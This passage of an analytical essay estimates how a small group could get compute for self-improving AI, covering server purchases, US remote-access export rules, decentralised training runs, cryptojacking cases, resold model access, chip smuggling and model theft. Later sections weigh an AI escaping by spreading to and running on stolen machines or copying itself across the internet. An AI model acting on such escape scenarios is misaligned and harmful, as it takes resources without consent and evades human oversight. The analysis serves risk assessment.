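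The biggest uncertainty is what the server will be worth later. SemiAnalysis's index for the H100 fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, which hurt buyers who had hoped to rent out their chips. The shortage of early 2026 pushed contract prices up again. In Sarı's index, the median price of chips released between 2020 and 2023, which include the H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60 between October 2024 and November 2026, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. A server can evidently keep much of its value for several years, but the owner takes the loss if a surplus like the one in November lasts.

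Owners do have secure access. In February 2026 a group with its own server could keep working, while one that rented by the hour might have had to stop mid-project. Buying therefore makes sense for research that keeps eight chips busy every day, but usually not for a single large run. A thousand H100s cost $40 million, three times the rent for a 10^25 run. With cooling they need about 1.6 megawatts, far more than an ordinary office can supply, so the buyer would still have to rent space in a data centre.

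The group could also combine the two by testing ideas on its own server, where an extra experiment costs little more than the electricity, and renting a large cluster only when it had a method worth scaling up. It would then pay rent for only a few big runs, and very few of those would be mistakes, provided that the small tests were a good guide to what works at larger scale.

### Licences and visibility

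A company in the United States that buys one server for its own office isn't exporting anything and needs no export licence. Elsewhere, the rules depend on both where the customer is based and where the chips are.

Until recently, American export controls covered the shipment of chips but not their use from abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency. BIS held that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore use chips it wasn't allowed to import by renting them in another country.

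A new rule narrowed that gap on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule aimed to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

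The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that pool their work over a network count as one. A Chinese start-up with the whole allowance to itself could still complete a 10^25-operation training run in about eight and a half months, so the rule restricts large Chinese companies much more than small ones.

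Even a single server may be harder to get in some other countries. The same rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying companies based in the United States. Ten people in São Paulo who ordered a server from abroad would normally have to wait for their supplier to get a licence, while the Brazilian office of an American company might not. Morrison Foerster advises data-centre operators to review how they check their customers, so people who rent chips can expect more questions about who owns their company.

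None of these export rules depends on what the customer plans to train. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires a developer that offers a model in the EU to notify the European Commission if training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that most small developers will never reach.

A lawful buyer or renter is easy to identify but attracts little public attention. The seller of a server knows who bought it, but people passing the building wouldn't notice the machine, which uses about as much power as four electric kettles. A cloud company knows the customer's name and payment details, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It may not know what the program does, but a thousand chips running at full load for six months look very much like a training run.

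In 2000, Yudkowsky expected to use one powerful machine, which he wanted to rent quietly. He hoped to find a supercomputer company that either believed in the project or was willing to overlook it. His group would have had to persuade only one supplier, whereas the 1999 scheme needed the cooperation of computer owners all over the world.

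## Computers scattered over the internet

Several start-ups now train models much as Yudkowsky imagined in 1999, on machines whose owners lend or rent them out over the internet. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, and the largest data centres each held less than 2% of that. Many of the other chips may sit idle for long periods. If our ten people could borrow one chip in a thousand, they would have 15,700, almost two thousand times their own hardware.

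Ordinary training can't use computers scattered over the internet, because the machines have to exchange corrections after every batch of text. These exchanges are why home computers would need 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. To cut each exchange to ten minutes at 60 megabits per second, the model could have only about 600 million parameters, less than half the size of GPT-2.

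### Sending less, and less often

The most important remedy is to synchronise rarely. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each participant trains a full copy of the model on its own text for many steps without contacting the others. The participants then average their changes, and all continue from the result. In the DiLoCo experiments, up to 500 local steps between exchanges did little harm. Exchanging once every 500 steps cuts the traffic 500-fold, which reduces the 5,000 years to ten.

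The copies drift apart between exchanges, though, and the more copies there are, the worse their average gets. Epoch AI takes from later experiments that using eight participants instead of one had the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, then for N participants

penalty = 1.5^(ln N / ln 8)

which gives about 6 for 10,000 participants. Their machines would then do the work of about 1,700 machines in one place. Nobody has measured this. It is an extrapolation from very small numbers of participants, which Epoch AI itself calls naive, and the true penalty could be much larger or smaller.

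Participants can also send smaller updates. Rounding each correction from 32 bits to 8, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-1, cuts the traffic to a quarter. It saves far more to send only the largest corrections. The sender keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to the next update, so that small corrections get through eventually if they keep pointing the same way. The start-up Covenant AI used a version of this to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. From every 4,096 corrections, each participant sent the 64 largest, using 2 bits for the value and 12 bits for its position. The saving is

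(4,096 × 32) / (64 × (2 + 12)) ≈ 146

Covenant's participants also trained for 30 steps between exchanges, so with compression they sent about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training. That would cut the 5,000 years to about 14 months. The same compression with 500 local steps would cut the time to less than a month, but compression and local steps each make the updates a little worse, and nobody has shown that a large model would still train well with that combination.

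The remaining traffic need not leave the chips idle, because participants can exchange one part of the model while they continue to train the rest. The drawback is that corrections arrive late, after the model has changed. INTELLECT-1 didn't overlap communication with training, and its machines trained for 38 minutes at a time and then waited for seven or eight. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression would have let the same connections support 64 times as much training compute, and that overlapping would have contributed a further factor of four. Together, these gains would have brought the total to about 1.5×10^25 FLOP, close to what OpenAI used for GPT-4.

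Reported waiting times can be too short for the connection speeds reported with them. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives a wait of 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, for participants who download at no more than 500 megabits per second and upload at 110. But one compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 16 gigabits, which takes almost two and a half minutes to upload at that speed, and every participant also has to download the updates of up to twenty others. The wait should have been around ten minutes, so the connections were probably several times faster than stated. At the stated speeds, the chips would have worked about two thirds of the time instead of 94.5%. The design would also fail with 10,000 participants, since nobody could download 10,000 updates per round.

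### Splitting the model

In all these methods, each participant has to hold the whole model. Covenant AI asked for at least eight B200s per participant, so our group's eight H100s would not have qualified. *Orion-100B*, a post by the rival developer Macrocosmos, puts the cost of such a machine at about $50 an hour and concludes that almost no one can join.

The start-up Pluralis instead gives each machine a few layers of the model. A machine processes a passage of text, sends its intermediate results to the machine with the next layers, and later receives corrections back from that machine. This suits large models well because when layers become twice as wide, the arithmetic in each layer quadruples but the results that cross the internet only double.

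The results passed between participants are still bulky. In Pluralis-8B, the company's latest model, a passage of 4,096 tokens would ordinarily produce 671 megabits at every handover, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis built the model so that a hundredth as many numbers convey the same results exactly, which cuts the handover to about 0.03 seconds. This design leaves the model with 8.6 billion adjustable parameters instead of about 12 billion, though the reduction didn't slow learning in the company's smaller tests. Splitting the model also makes the whole chain as slow as its slowest link and much more sensitive to latency. Once participants met the minimum bandwidth, extra bandwidth didn't speed up the run, but shorter delays and better chips did.

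Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, try to remove the handovers from training. Each block of layers has its own task, recovering the right answer from a version with a certain amount of noise added, so it can learn without waiting for the other blocks. On a small text collection, their model reached a loss of 1.36, against about 1.32 for an ordinary transformer. In a simulation of an unreliable network, the model did as well when 86% of the updates arrived before the deadline as when all of them did, but quality fell sharply below about 60%. Waiting long enough to collect the 86% made each round almost five times as long. These models are tiny, so the method is still far from an option for developing advanced AI.

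Reinforcement learning needs much less communication than pretraining. A remote machine downloads the current model, attempts some tasks and sends back the text. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the download is 64 gigabytes, which takes about 12 minutes at 700 megabits per second. An attempt of 20,000 tokens is about 80 kilobytes, which a home connection uploads in a hundredth of a second. The attempts come from a model that is typically two to five updates out of date, and somebody still needs well-connected chips to update the model. Prime Intellect used this arrangement for INTELLECT-2, with more than 800 remote machines.

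### What the runs produced

The table lists the main pretraining runs over the internet and, for comparison, Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres. The compute figures for Consilience, Covenant-72B and Llama 2 are six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The last column gives the scores Lidin and colleagues measured on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of school and university subjects.

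| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis) | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1×10^22 | – |
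| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4×10^23 | 65.6% |

Consilience did no better than guessing, even though it used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. According to Epoch AI, INTELLECT-1 was about as good as a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Alibaba trained with similar compute around the same time, so training over the internet hadn't made it unusually bad. Pluralis had earlier trained an 8-billion-parameter model with its splitting method, Protocol Models, and a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a network of volunteers.

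Covenant-72B is the first of these models to match a well-known model of its size. It beats Llama 2 70B on MMLU with a little over half the compute, although it does slightly worse on several tests of common sense. Better training text probably explains part of why it needed less compute, since Covenant AI could use public collections that didn't exist when Meta trained Llama 2. But Llama 2 is old, and Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but called it a bit old-fashioned for 2026. The earlier formula for turning a compute deficit into years gives a similar delay of three years, since a run of 10^26 FLOP is about 210 times as large as Covenant-72B's and the formula assumes a sixfold yearly efficiency gain.

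Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse in later tests than the model Prime Intellect had started from. They can't tell whether the scattered machines were the cause, since other models trained by reinforcement learning have had similar trouble. Prime Intellect trained the next model, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

### Forty H100s

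Pluralis-8B is the best documented of these runs, and the closest to the popular idea of training on home computers. Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, 330 machines from outside the company took part, most of them with gaming or workstation cards. The model's final loss was close to that of a comparison run in a data centre. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison shows that relying on strangers' unreliable machines did little harm to training, but not how much the compression affected the loss.

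The chips taking part at any one time had a combined rated speed of about 40,000 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, the same as 40 H100s. The network did 63% as much training per unit of rated speed as a cluster of H100s would have, so about 26 H100s in one building could have done the same training. Renting them for 40 days at $2.74 an hour each costs about $68,000. At the same efficiency, the ten people could have done the training on their own server in a little over four months.

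Pluralis ran the first and last parts of the model entirely on its own machines, and kept four more in each of the five parts in between. If those were of the same type as the others, the company rather than the volunteers provided more than half of the computing power. The outside machines were more powerful than typical home computers. Pluralis required a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second and 80 gigabytes of main memory, and half of the machines had over 500 gigabytes, so many of them were probably servers.

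### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI expected that engineers would be able to solve the bandwidth problem and that gathering enough machines would be harder. One of its two measures of how many machines a developer might gather was Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move and the largest computing project of its kind so far. At its peak, Folding@home performed 2.43×10^18 FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. A network of that size could complete a training run of about 2×10^25 FLOP in a hundred days.

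About 4,100 H100s could do the same at 30% of their rated speed, and renting them for a hundred days costs $27 million. The largest company that still counts as a small developer has four times as many. Kryś and colleagues add that Folding@home's count, which came mostly from some 280,000 graphics chips, doesn't translate directly to AI, because protein simulations are very different work. Folding@home's volunteers could each work on a separate piece of the problem, while machines that train one model have to keep synchronizing it.

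The other measure is Bitcoin, whose network pays people for running computers. Epoch AI values the network's equipment at about $30 billion, based on a total speed of 943 exahashes per second and a cost of $30 million per exahash per second. The same money would buy a one-gigawatt AI data centre, which could complete a training run of 3×10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin's machines can't train AI because their chips do only one calculation. They do show how much hardware strangers will buy if the payment is good enough, but someone would have to fund similar payments for AI training.

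From these two cases, Epoch AI concluded that scattered networks might grow 30- to 3,000-fold and support runs 50 to 5,000 times as large as those of 2025. Compute in the largest scattered runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, scattered training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI did not expect it to catch up this decade. It thought the rapid growth could last three to six years, but at twentyfold a year even a 5,000-fold increase takes less than three years, so growth would have to slow well before the sixth year.

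A year later, growth already seems to have slowed. The largest runs of 2025 used up to 6×10^23 FLOP, so if the old trend had continued, the record would now be around 10^25 FLOP. The largest finished run by total compute appears to be Covenant-72B, announced by Covenant AI in March 2026, at 4.8×10^23 FLOP. It was already under way when Epoch AI made its forecast.

TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* gives the record to Orion-100B, which has 100 billion parameters. Macrocosmos trained it on 48 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in five American data centres, at about 65% of the speed of ordinary training. Even at their full rated speed, 48 A100s would need about a year to perform as many operations as went into Covenant-72B, so Orion-100B almost certainly took less compute to train, although it is the larger model. 0G, a blockchain company, has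 demonstrated a training framework at 107 billion parameters, but that is not the same as training a model of that size to completion.

One slow year doesn't refute the trend, because big runs are rare and a single one could restore it. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described a plan for a model 14 times as large as Covenant-72B. Training it on the same amount of text would take about 7×10^24 FLOP if every token passed through the whole model, which is not far below the trend. So far, though, Epoch AI's doubts about scattered training reaching the frontier look better founded than its hopes for several more years of rapid growth.

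Engineering, as well as recruitment, limited the Pluralis run. Applicants from 612 internet addresses tried to join, but Pluralis admitted 208 of them because it allowed only about 60 outside machines at a time. More machines would have meant more copies of each part of the model, and with too many copies, averaging no longer keeps them in sync. Even if Pluralis could have used all 612 at once, they would have added up to fewer than 200 H100s, assuming they were like the ones it admitted.

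### Working with strangers

People who lend their machines can switch them off. Pluralis counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days. A new machine needed about seven hours to catch up before its work counted, so somebody who lent a gaming computer for the evening would have contributed nothing. The network dropped any machine that failed in two out of three exchanges. About two thirds of the way through training, a large group of machines left at once and the loss rose, but it recovered within a few thousand steps.

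Other participants may cheat, especially if they get paid. Covenant AI's participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network with its own currency, so they had a reason to send in fake or copied work. A checking program therefore measured how much a participant's update improved the model's predictions on a little of the participant's assigned text and on a little other text. If the update helped more with the other text, the participant had probably not done the assigned work and got a negative score. Covenant AI also scaled down unusually large updates so that no single participant could ruin the model.

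With this checking, the network used updates from an average of 16.9 of the 24.4 participants who sent them in each round, so nearly a third of the work was wasted or held in reserve. The figures from Lidin and colleagues imply about 5,500 rounds. At April's price of $3.68 an hour for a B200, the participants' time comes to about $1.4 million. The same training in one data centre, without waiting or unused updates, would have cost about $0.9 million. Scattered compute therefore saves money only if the owners accept well under the market price for their computers, as volunteers do.

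A network also needs somebody to run it, and the people involved can quarrel. Not long after finishing its model, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder of controlling what was supposed to belong to everyone, and the network's currency fell by 15%, as The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reported. Such a dispute can sharply cut the pay of participants who earn the network's currency.

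For a group with a secret algorithm, the biggest drawback may be that it has to recruit outsiders. Pluralis ran a public dashboard, and Covenant AI's participants coordinated through a public blockchain. Publicity was one of Yudkowsky's reasons for abandoning his internet plan in 2000. In a run like Covenant's, every participant also has a complete copy of the model and could keep it, sell it or give it away. This didn't matter for Covenant AI, which released the model to everyone. Splitting the model protects it better. Each of Pluralis's volunteers held only one of seven parts, although the company's own machines held all of them. But volunteers still have to run the training program, and anyone who studies it can learn the method. If a frontier developer is among the volunteers, or hears about the method from one of them, the ten people lose their only advantage.

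Kryś and colleagues worry about a network that nobody can shut down because no one controls it. They noted in 2025 that no training network had yet reached that point. Neither of the two big runs of 2026 did either, because each depended on central parts that someone could have targeted to try to stop it. Pluralis had a single service that decided which machines could join, and Covenant AI relied on its checking program and on one company's online storage.

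### When one company owns all the machines

Large companies also train single models in several places, and people often confuse this with what the start-ups do. Kryś and colleagues call it distributed training, and reserve "decentralised" for networks of independent contributors. OpenAI used several data centres for GPT-4.5, as Google did for Gemini 1.5. Companies usually do this because of electricity, since ten sites that each need one gigawatt are easier to supply than one site that needs ten. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI expects that much of the compute in such a run would in practice go to generating training text and attempts for reinforcement learning, which are easier to divide between sites than pretraining.

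Such a company has thousands of identical chips at each site and connects the sites with its own optical fibre. It doesn't have to recruit or pay people to lend machines, check for fake work, or show its model to outsiders. Its success is therefore weak evidence that a small developer could do the same with borrowed machines.

The start-ups' methods overlap with those of frontier developers. DiLoCo came from Google DeepMind, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, adapts it to keep large training runs going when hardware fails. Kryś and colleagues point out that frontier developers can quickly adopt anything useful that the start-ups invent. Better low-communication training may therefore let small developers use more machines without bringing them any closer to the frontier.

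### What a self-improving project could send out

Building self-improving AI takes more than a big training run, and some of the other work hardly needs a network. If the ten people want to test a hundred ideas on small models, they can send each idea to a different machine, which returns a few numbers when it finishes. The machines don't have to communicate with each other, so if one disappears, the group loses only one test. But each test has to fit on one machine, so the tests can't show how a method behaves in large models.

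AI researchers can also work far apart if each one fits on its owner's machine. The compressed Qwen 3.8 27B fits on a gaming card and writes only a few hundred bytes of text per second. A model too big for any single machine is much harder to spread over the internet, because every token has to pass through all the machines before the model can start on the next. With seven machines and the 28-millisecond delay that was typical in the Pluralis run, that takes about 0.2 seconds, or five tokens per second. At that speed, the 22,276 tokens that Qwen used for its pelican would take more than an hour. Such a chain can serve many users at once, so its total output might be respectable, but an AI researcher that has to finish one thought before starting the next would be very slow.

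Slow links do the most damage when each version of the AI designs the next one. They also hinder pretraining a large new model, though remedies with their own drawbacks make it possible. Reinforcement learning on an existing open-weight model is better suited to scattered computers. The ten people could update the model on their own server while remote machines produce the attempts it learns from. But in the INTELLECT-2 run, the remote machines used only four times as much compute as the ones that updated the model. At that ratio, the server's eight H100s could keep up with borrowed machines equivalent to about 32 H100s, and any additional machines would have to wait for the server.

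## Compute obtained illegally

Pluralis and Covenant AI used machines that people lent voluntarily. A small developer could also take computing power without permission. In many stories about self-improving AI, the program escapes its limits this way, by spreading to other people's computers.

Illicit compute is compute used without its owner's consent, or hardware acquired illegally. It includes unpaid cloud accounts, other people's computers, and chips obtained in breach of export controls. It does not include unauthorised access to closed models, because the customer of an illicit reseller gets a model's answers but no control over the chips. A thief who copies a finished model or a secret training method gets what someone else's compute produced, and may need little compute of their own.

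### What illegal miners took and earned

There is no well-documented case of anyone training a large model on stolen machines, so the best evidence comes from illegal cryptocurrency mining. Miners earn coins by running huge numbers of calculations, and a thief who mines on someone else's machines pays for neither hardware nor electricity. In a few cases, the authorities have stated both the value of the compute and the offender's earnings.

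Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, obtained US$5.4 million worth of cloud computing from Amazon and Google between November 2017 and March 2018. The Singapore Police Force's *Crime Files* (2024) reports that he mined 1,468 units of the currency ether and sold 203 for almost $350,000, which was in Singapore dollars according to The Star (2022), or about US$250,000. At the same price, all his ether would have been worth about US$1.8 million. SecurityWeek reported that he was briefly one of the largest consumers of data on Amazon's cloud.

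Charles Parks, an American cryptocurrency influencer, stole more than $3.5 million worth of cloud computing in eight months of 2021 and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York (*Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*).

Two smaller cases involved people who already had access to research supercomputers. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021) describes a user of NSF-funded machines who mined about 78 bitcoins at an estimated cost of more than $152,000. The coins were worth only $8,000 to $10,000 at the time, according to CoinDesk's *US Government Bans Researcher for Supercomputer Bitcoin Mining* (2014). The Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using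 CSIRO supercomputers* (2020) covers the other case, that of a contractor at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

| Offender | Compute taken | Coins mined | Earned per dollar of compute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho | US$5.4 million | about US$1.8 million | 34 cents | Ten years in prison, partly for other offences |
| Parks | over $3.5 million | nearly $1 million | under 29 cents | A year and a day in prison, $500,000 forfeited |
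| NSF user | over $152,000 | $8,000–$10,000 | 5–7 cents | No prosecution; exclusion and community service |
| CSIRO contractor | at least A$76,000 | about A$9,400 | 12 cents | 15-month sentence served in the community |

Stolen compute may be more valuable for AI than these low returns suggest. Mining on cloud servers or supercomputers earns little because honest miners use specialised machines and cheap electricity, but a stolen H100 does the same arithmetic for a training run as a rented one. The cases are more useful as a guide to how much compute one person has managed to take.

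At Amazon's September 2026 price of $6.88 per H100-hour, Ho's US$5.4 million would buy about 785,000 chip-hours, enough to run 270 H100s for four months and perform about 1.7×10^24 FLOP. That is eleven times what our group's server does in a year, but half of what DeepSeek used to train V3 and a sixtieth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. The ten people could rent the same number of chip-hours from specialist firms for $2.2 million.

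Court cases cover only offenders whom the authorities found. In *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) traced payments to the accounts named in malicious software, which also covers offenders still at large. They found 2,235 campaigns that had mined about $58 million worth of Monero, a currency popular with criminals. This was more than 4.3% of all Monero. The top ten campaigns earned more than all the others together. The largest had earned about $20 million in just under three years and was still running, and the next largest had earned $8 million. Renting the chips for a 10^25 run costs $13 million, so only the largest campaign had earned enough to do it.

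### A million gaming computers

In 2018 Chinese police arrested 20 people over mining software on about a million computers. Most of the machines were in internet cafés, and the software earned some 15 million yuan, or about $2 million, according to Security Boulevard's *Chinese arrest 20 in major Crypto Currency Mining scam* (2018). CoinDesk's *1 Million Computers Hacked to Mine $2 Million-Worth of Cryptos* reports that the software earned this over two years, so each computer earned about a dollar a year on average.

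A million gaming computers could together perform 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days, which sounds like enough to train a very large model. This assumes that each had a mid-range graphics card of the time, rated at about 4 trillion FLOP per second, and ran at 30% of that speed.

But a card of that kind typically earned about a dollar a day if it mined around the clock. If these machines earned a dollar a year, the operators were getting well under 1% of their capacity, perhaps because customers were using the computers, or because many were switched off or never ran the software properly. Even at 1%, the pool would perform only 10^23 FLOP in a hundred days, which our group's own server could do in eight months. Epoch AI's rough penalty for training with many participants would cut a million machines' output by a further factor of about 15, to an amount the server could match in less than three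 weeks.

This estimate is crude, and a thief might get more compute from newer machines. It also leaves out memory. Cards like these had around six gigabytes. If each card has to hold the whole model, the pool can only train models with up to a few hundred million parameters, far smaller than modern ones.

Counts of virtual servers can mislead in the same way. Constantinescu (2024) reports in *Cryptojacking Mastermind Accused of Illegally Mining Over $2 Million Arrested in Ukraine* that one suspect allegedly created a million of them. A virtual server is only a share of a physical machine, and the suspect allegedly earned about $2 from each.

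### The discount on stolen compute

A pool of stolen machines usually contains many different chips, some too slow to keep up with the rest and others with too little memory. The owners can also take their machines back at any time. Amazon suspended Ho's account in January 2018, about two months after he started, roughly the time it took to train DeepSeek's V3. The developers lose little work if they have saved a recent copy of the model elsewhere, but they have to find new machines before they can continue.

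Replacing lost machines takes capacity and, above all, time that the group could have spent on research. The group also has nobody to call when something breaks. Meta's staff could restart Llama 3's training quickly because they controlled the building, but a thief has to work around every fault remotely.

Suppose half of a pool's rated capacity is on suitable machines, those machines are available two thirds of the time, and a fifth of what remains goes into keeping the pool together. The useful share is then

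0.5 × 2/3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.27

or about a quarter, before any losses from slow connections. These inputs are guesses. A stolen account at a large cloud company would do much better on the first of them, since its chips are identical and well connected, but the company can switch off all of them at once.

Legal risk may cost more than all of this. Renting enough H100s for a 10^24 run costs $1.3 million. If the ten people value a year out of prison at only their $200,000 salaries, a one-in-three chance of two years in prison for everyone costs them

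10 × 2 × $200,000 × 1/3 ≈ $1.3 million

so at those odds they would gain nothing by stealing the compute, even if it worked as well as rented chips. Most people value their freedom more highly than that. A group with a promising method also has a good chance of raising the money lawfully, and investors would hardly want a company whose main asset came from a crime. Theft makes more sense for people who can't raise money, or for an AI that nobody can put in prison.

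### An AI on stolen machines

In 2009 the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argued in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* that an AI, like a firm, has to spend most of its resources on staying in operation and can reinvest only its profit, which he put at a tenth. An AI in a laboratory that paid its bills could spend all its time improving itself, but laboratories have limited hardware. He thought an AI running on stolen machines was also unlikely to spend more than a tenth of its resources on basic research.

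Hall also assumed that 30,000 researchers were together improving AI at about the pace of Moore's law. One human-level AI working alone and full time would then improve itself by only about 0.002% a year. It would improve much faster by working as an accountant and buying new hardware with its salary. As it got better at making improvements, everyone else would too, and buying their improvements would still be the better deal. Hall concluded that an AI that tried to improve itself alone would fall further behind the market over time.

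He gave no evidence that the limit for stolen machines is a tenth. A thief doesn't pay for chips or electricity, so the share left for research could be much higher than an honest firm's profit margin. It could also be lower if machines kept disappearing. The exact share is not that important, though. Even a tenth of Ho's 270 H100s is 27, more than three times what our group owns. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, losing nine tenths of the compute sets a developer back only about 1.3 years.

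Hall's assumption about the AI's productivity has held up less well. Chan and colleagues' estimate implies that one H100 could run more than 20 AI researchers, so even a tenth of Ho's pool could run about 600, enough for a serious research group. But Hall's conclusion might still hold, because a frontier developer could run 20 million and would have far more chips for experiments.

The mining cases also support his view that trading is better than working alone, since the offenders turned computing power into money they could spend on anything. But graphics chips have earned much less from mining since September 2022, when Ethereum, the network whose currency Ho mined, stopped rewarding miners.

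A related argument from 2026 is that an AI copying itself across the internet would struggle to pay for its own compute. Hosting one of the largest open models is technically difficult, and expensive for anyone without a data centre's economies of scale. An AI that had to support itself would compete for chips with companies and governments running better models. Someone who had GPT-3 in 2011 could have become rich, because nobody else had anything comparable, but today a business built on it would quickly lose to rivals with newer models. More efficient models wouldn't change this, since the rivals would benefit from them too.

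This argument is convincing for an AI that has to earn enough to pay for its compute. It is less convincing when somebody else is unknowingly paying for the chips, or when a group wants the model for its own research and has no customers to lose. A thief who runs a mediocre model on stolen machines gives up whatever else the machines could earn, but that is a much smaller obstacle than having to pay rent for them.

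Running an existing model is also far less demanding than training one. Copies that each fit on one machine don't need fast connections, and losing a machine loses only one copy's unfinished work. The compressed Qwen 3.8 27B writes at most about 60 tokens a second, or 5 million a day, on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Chan and colleagues allow 500,000 tokens for a task that takes a human researcher a day, so a hundred such cards could produce enough text to do the work of a thousand AI researchers. But the model would have to be good enough for the job, and few gaming computers have that much memory.

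### Resold access to models

Our group might prefer a closed model, since the best ones are stronger than anything it can download. OpenAI and Anthropic limit how customers can use their models to build competitors, and they don't sell to customers in every country. Unofficial resellers offer a way around both restrictions.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services, which researchers had used for 187 academic papers. They tested three in detail by comparing their answers with those from the official services. Of the 24 models on offer, 11 failed an identity test that had been right 96% of the time in a trial with known models. One seller charged the full official price for GPT-5, but the answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a home computer.

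A model could pass the identity test and still perform worse than it did through the official provider. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three sellers, but it answered only about 37% of medical questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money. They also cite, only as background, an earlier measurement in which customers received between 36% and 52% of the value they would have got from OpenAI. The more expensive services weren't better, and four of the 17 services had closed by the time the paper appeared.

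For a small developer, bad answers may be worse than no answers. If the ten people relied on a reseller's model to plan their experiments, they might spend months of chip time following advice from a much weaker model than the one they thought they were using. If they used its answers for distillation, they would be training their own model to imitate the weaker one.

Criminals still seem to find such access useful. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post about attacks by people using AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked increase in such attacks since September. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".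 It also said the tools gave attackers no new capability. This is good evidence that people with few chips can use strong models, but it doesn't show how much the resellers contributed, since open models can be used without one.

### Chips that evade export controls

Smuggling involves far more hardware than any of the mining cases. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and newer H200s. At $40,000 each, that would be about 4,000 chips.

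Most of these chips probably went to companies rather than small groups. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that Chinese distributors had sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in three months, often to suppliers of data centres for Chinese AI companies. In January 2024, Reuters found from public tenders that universities, state research institutes and military bodies had also bought small batches. Tsinghua University in Beijing had bought about 80 A100s since the controls began in 2022, ten times as many chips as our group owns.

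Smuggled chips cost more than legal ones. According to the Financial Times, a set of eight B200s sold in China for about 50% more than in the United States. Smuggling therefore helps a developer who can't legally buy chips, but not one who can't afford them. Small Chinese developers can still legally rent such chips in another country.

### Stealing the model or the method

A finished model can be worth far more than the most compute any individual is known to have stolen. Renting the chips for a 10^26 run costs about $130 million, and a thief who copied the resulting model would benefit from sixty times as much computation as Ho's cloud accounts could buy today.

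Meta's first Llama models leaked in March 2023, when somebody posted them on a public forum about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. Anyone could then download the largest model, which had taken about 5.5×10^23 FLOP to train. Our group's server would need more than three and a half years to do that much computation.

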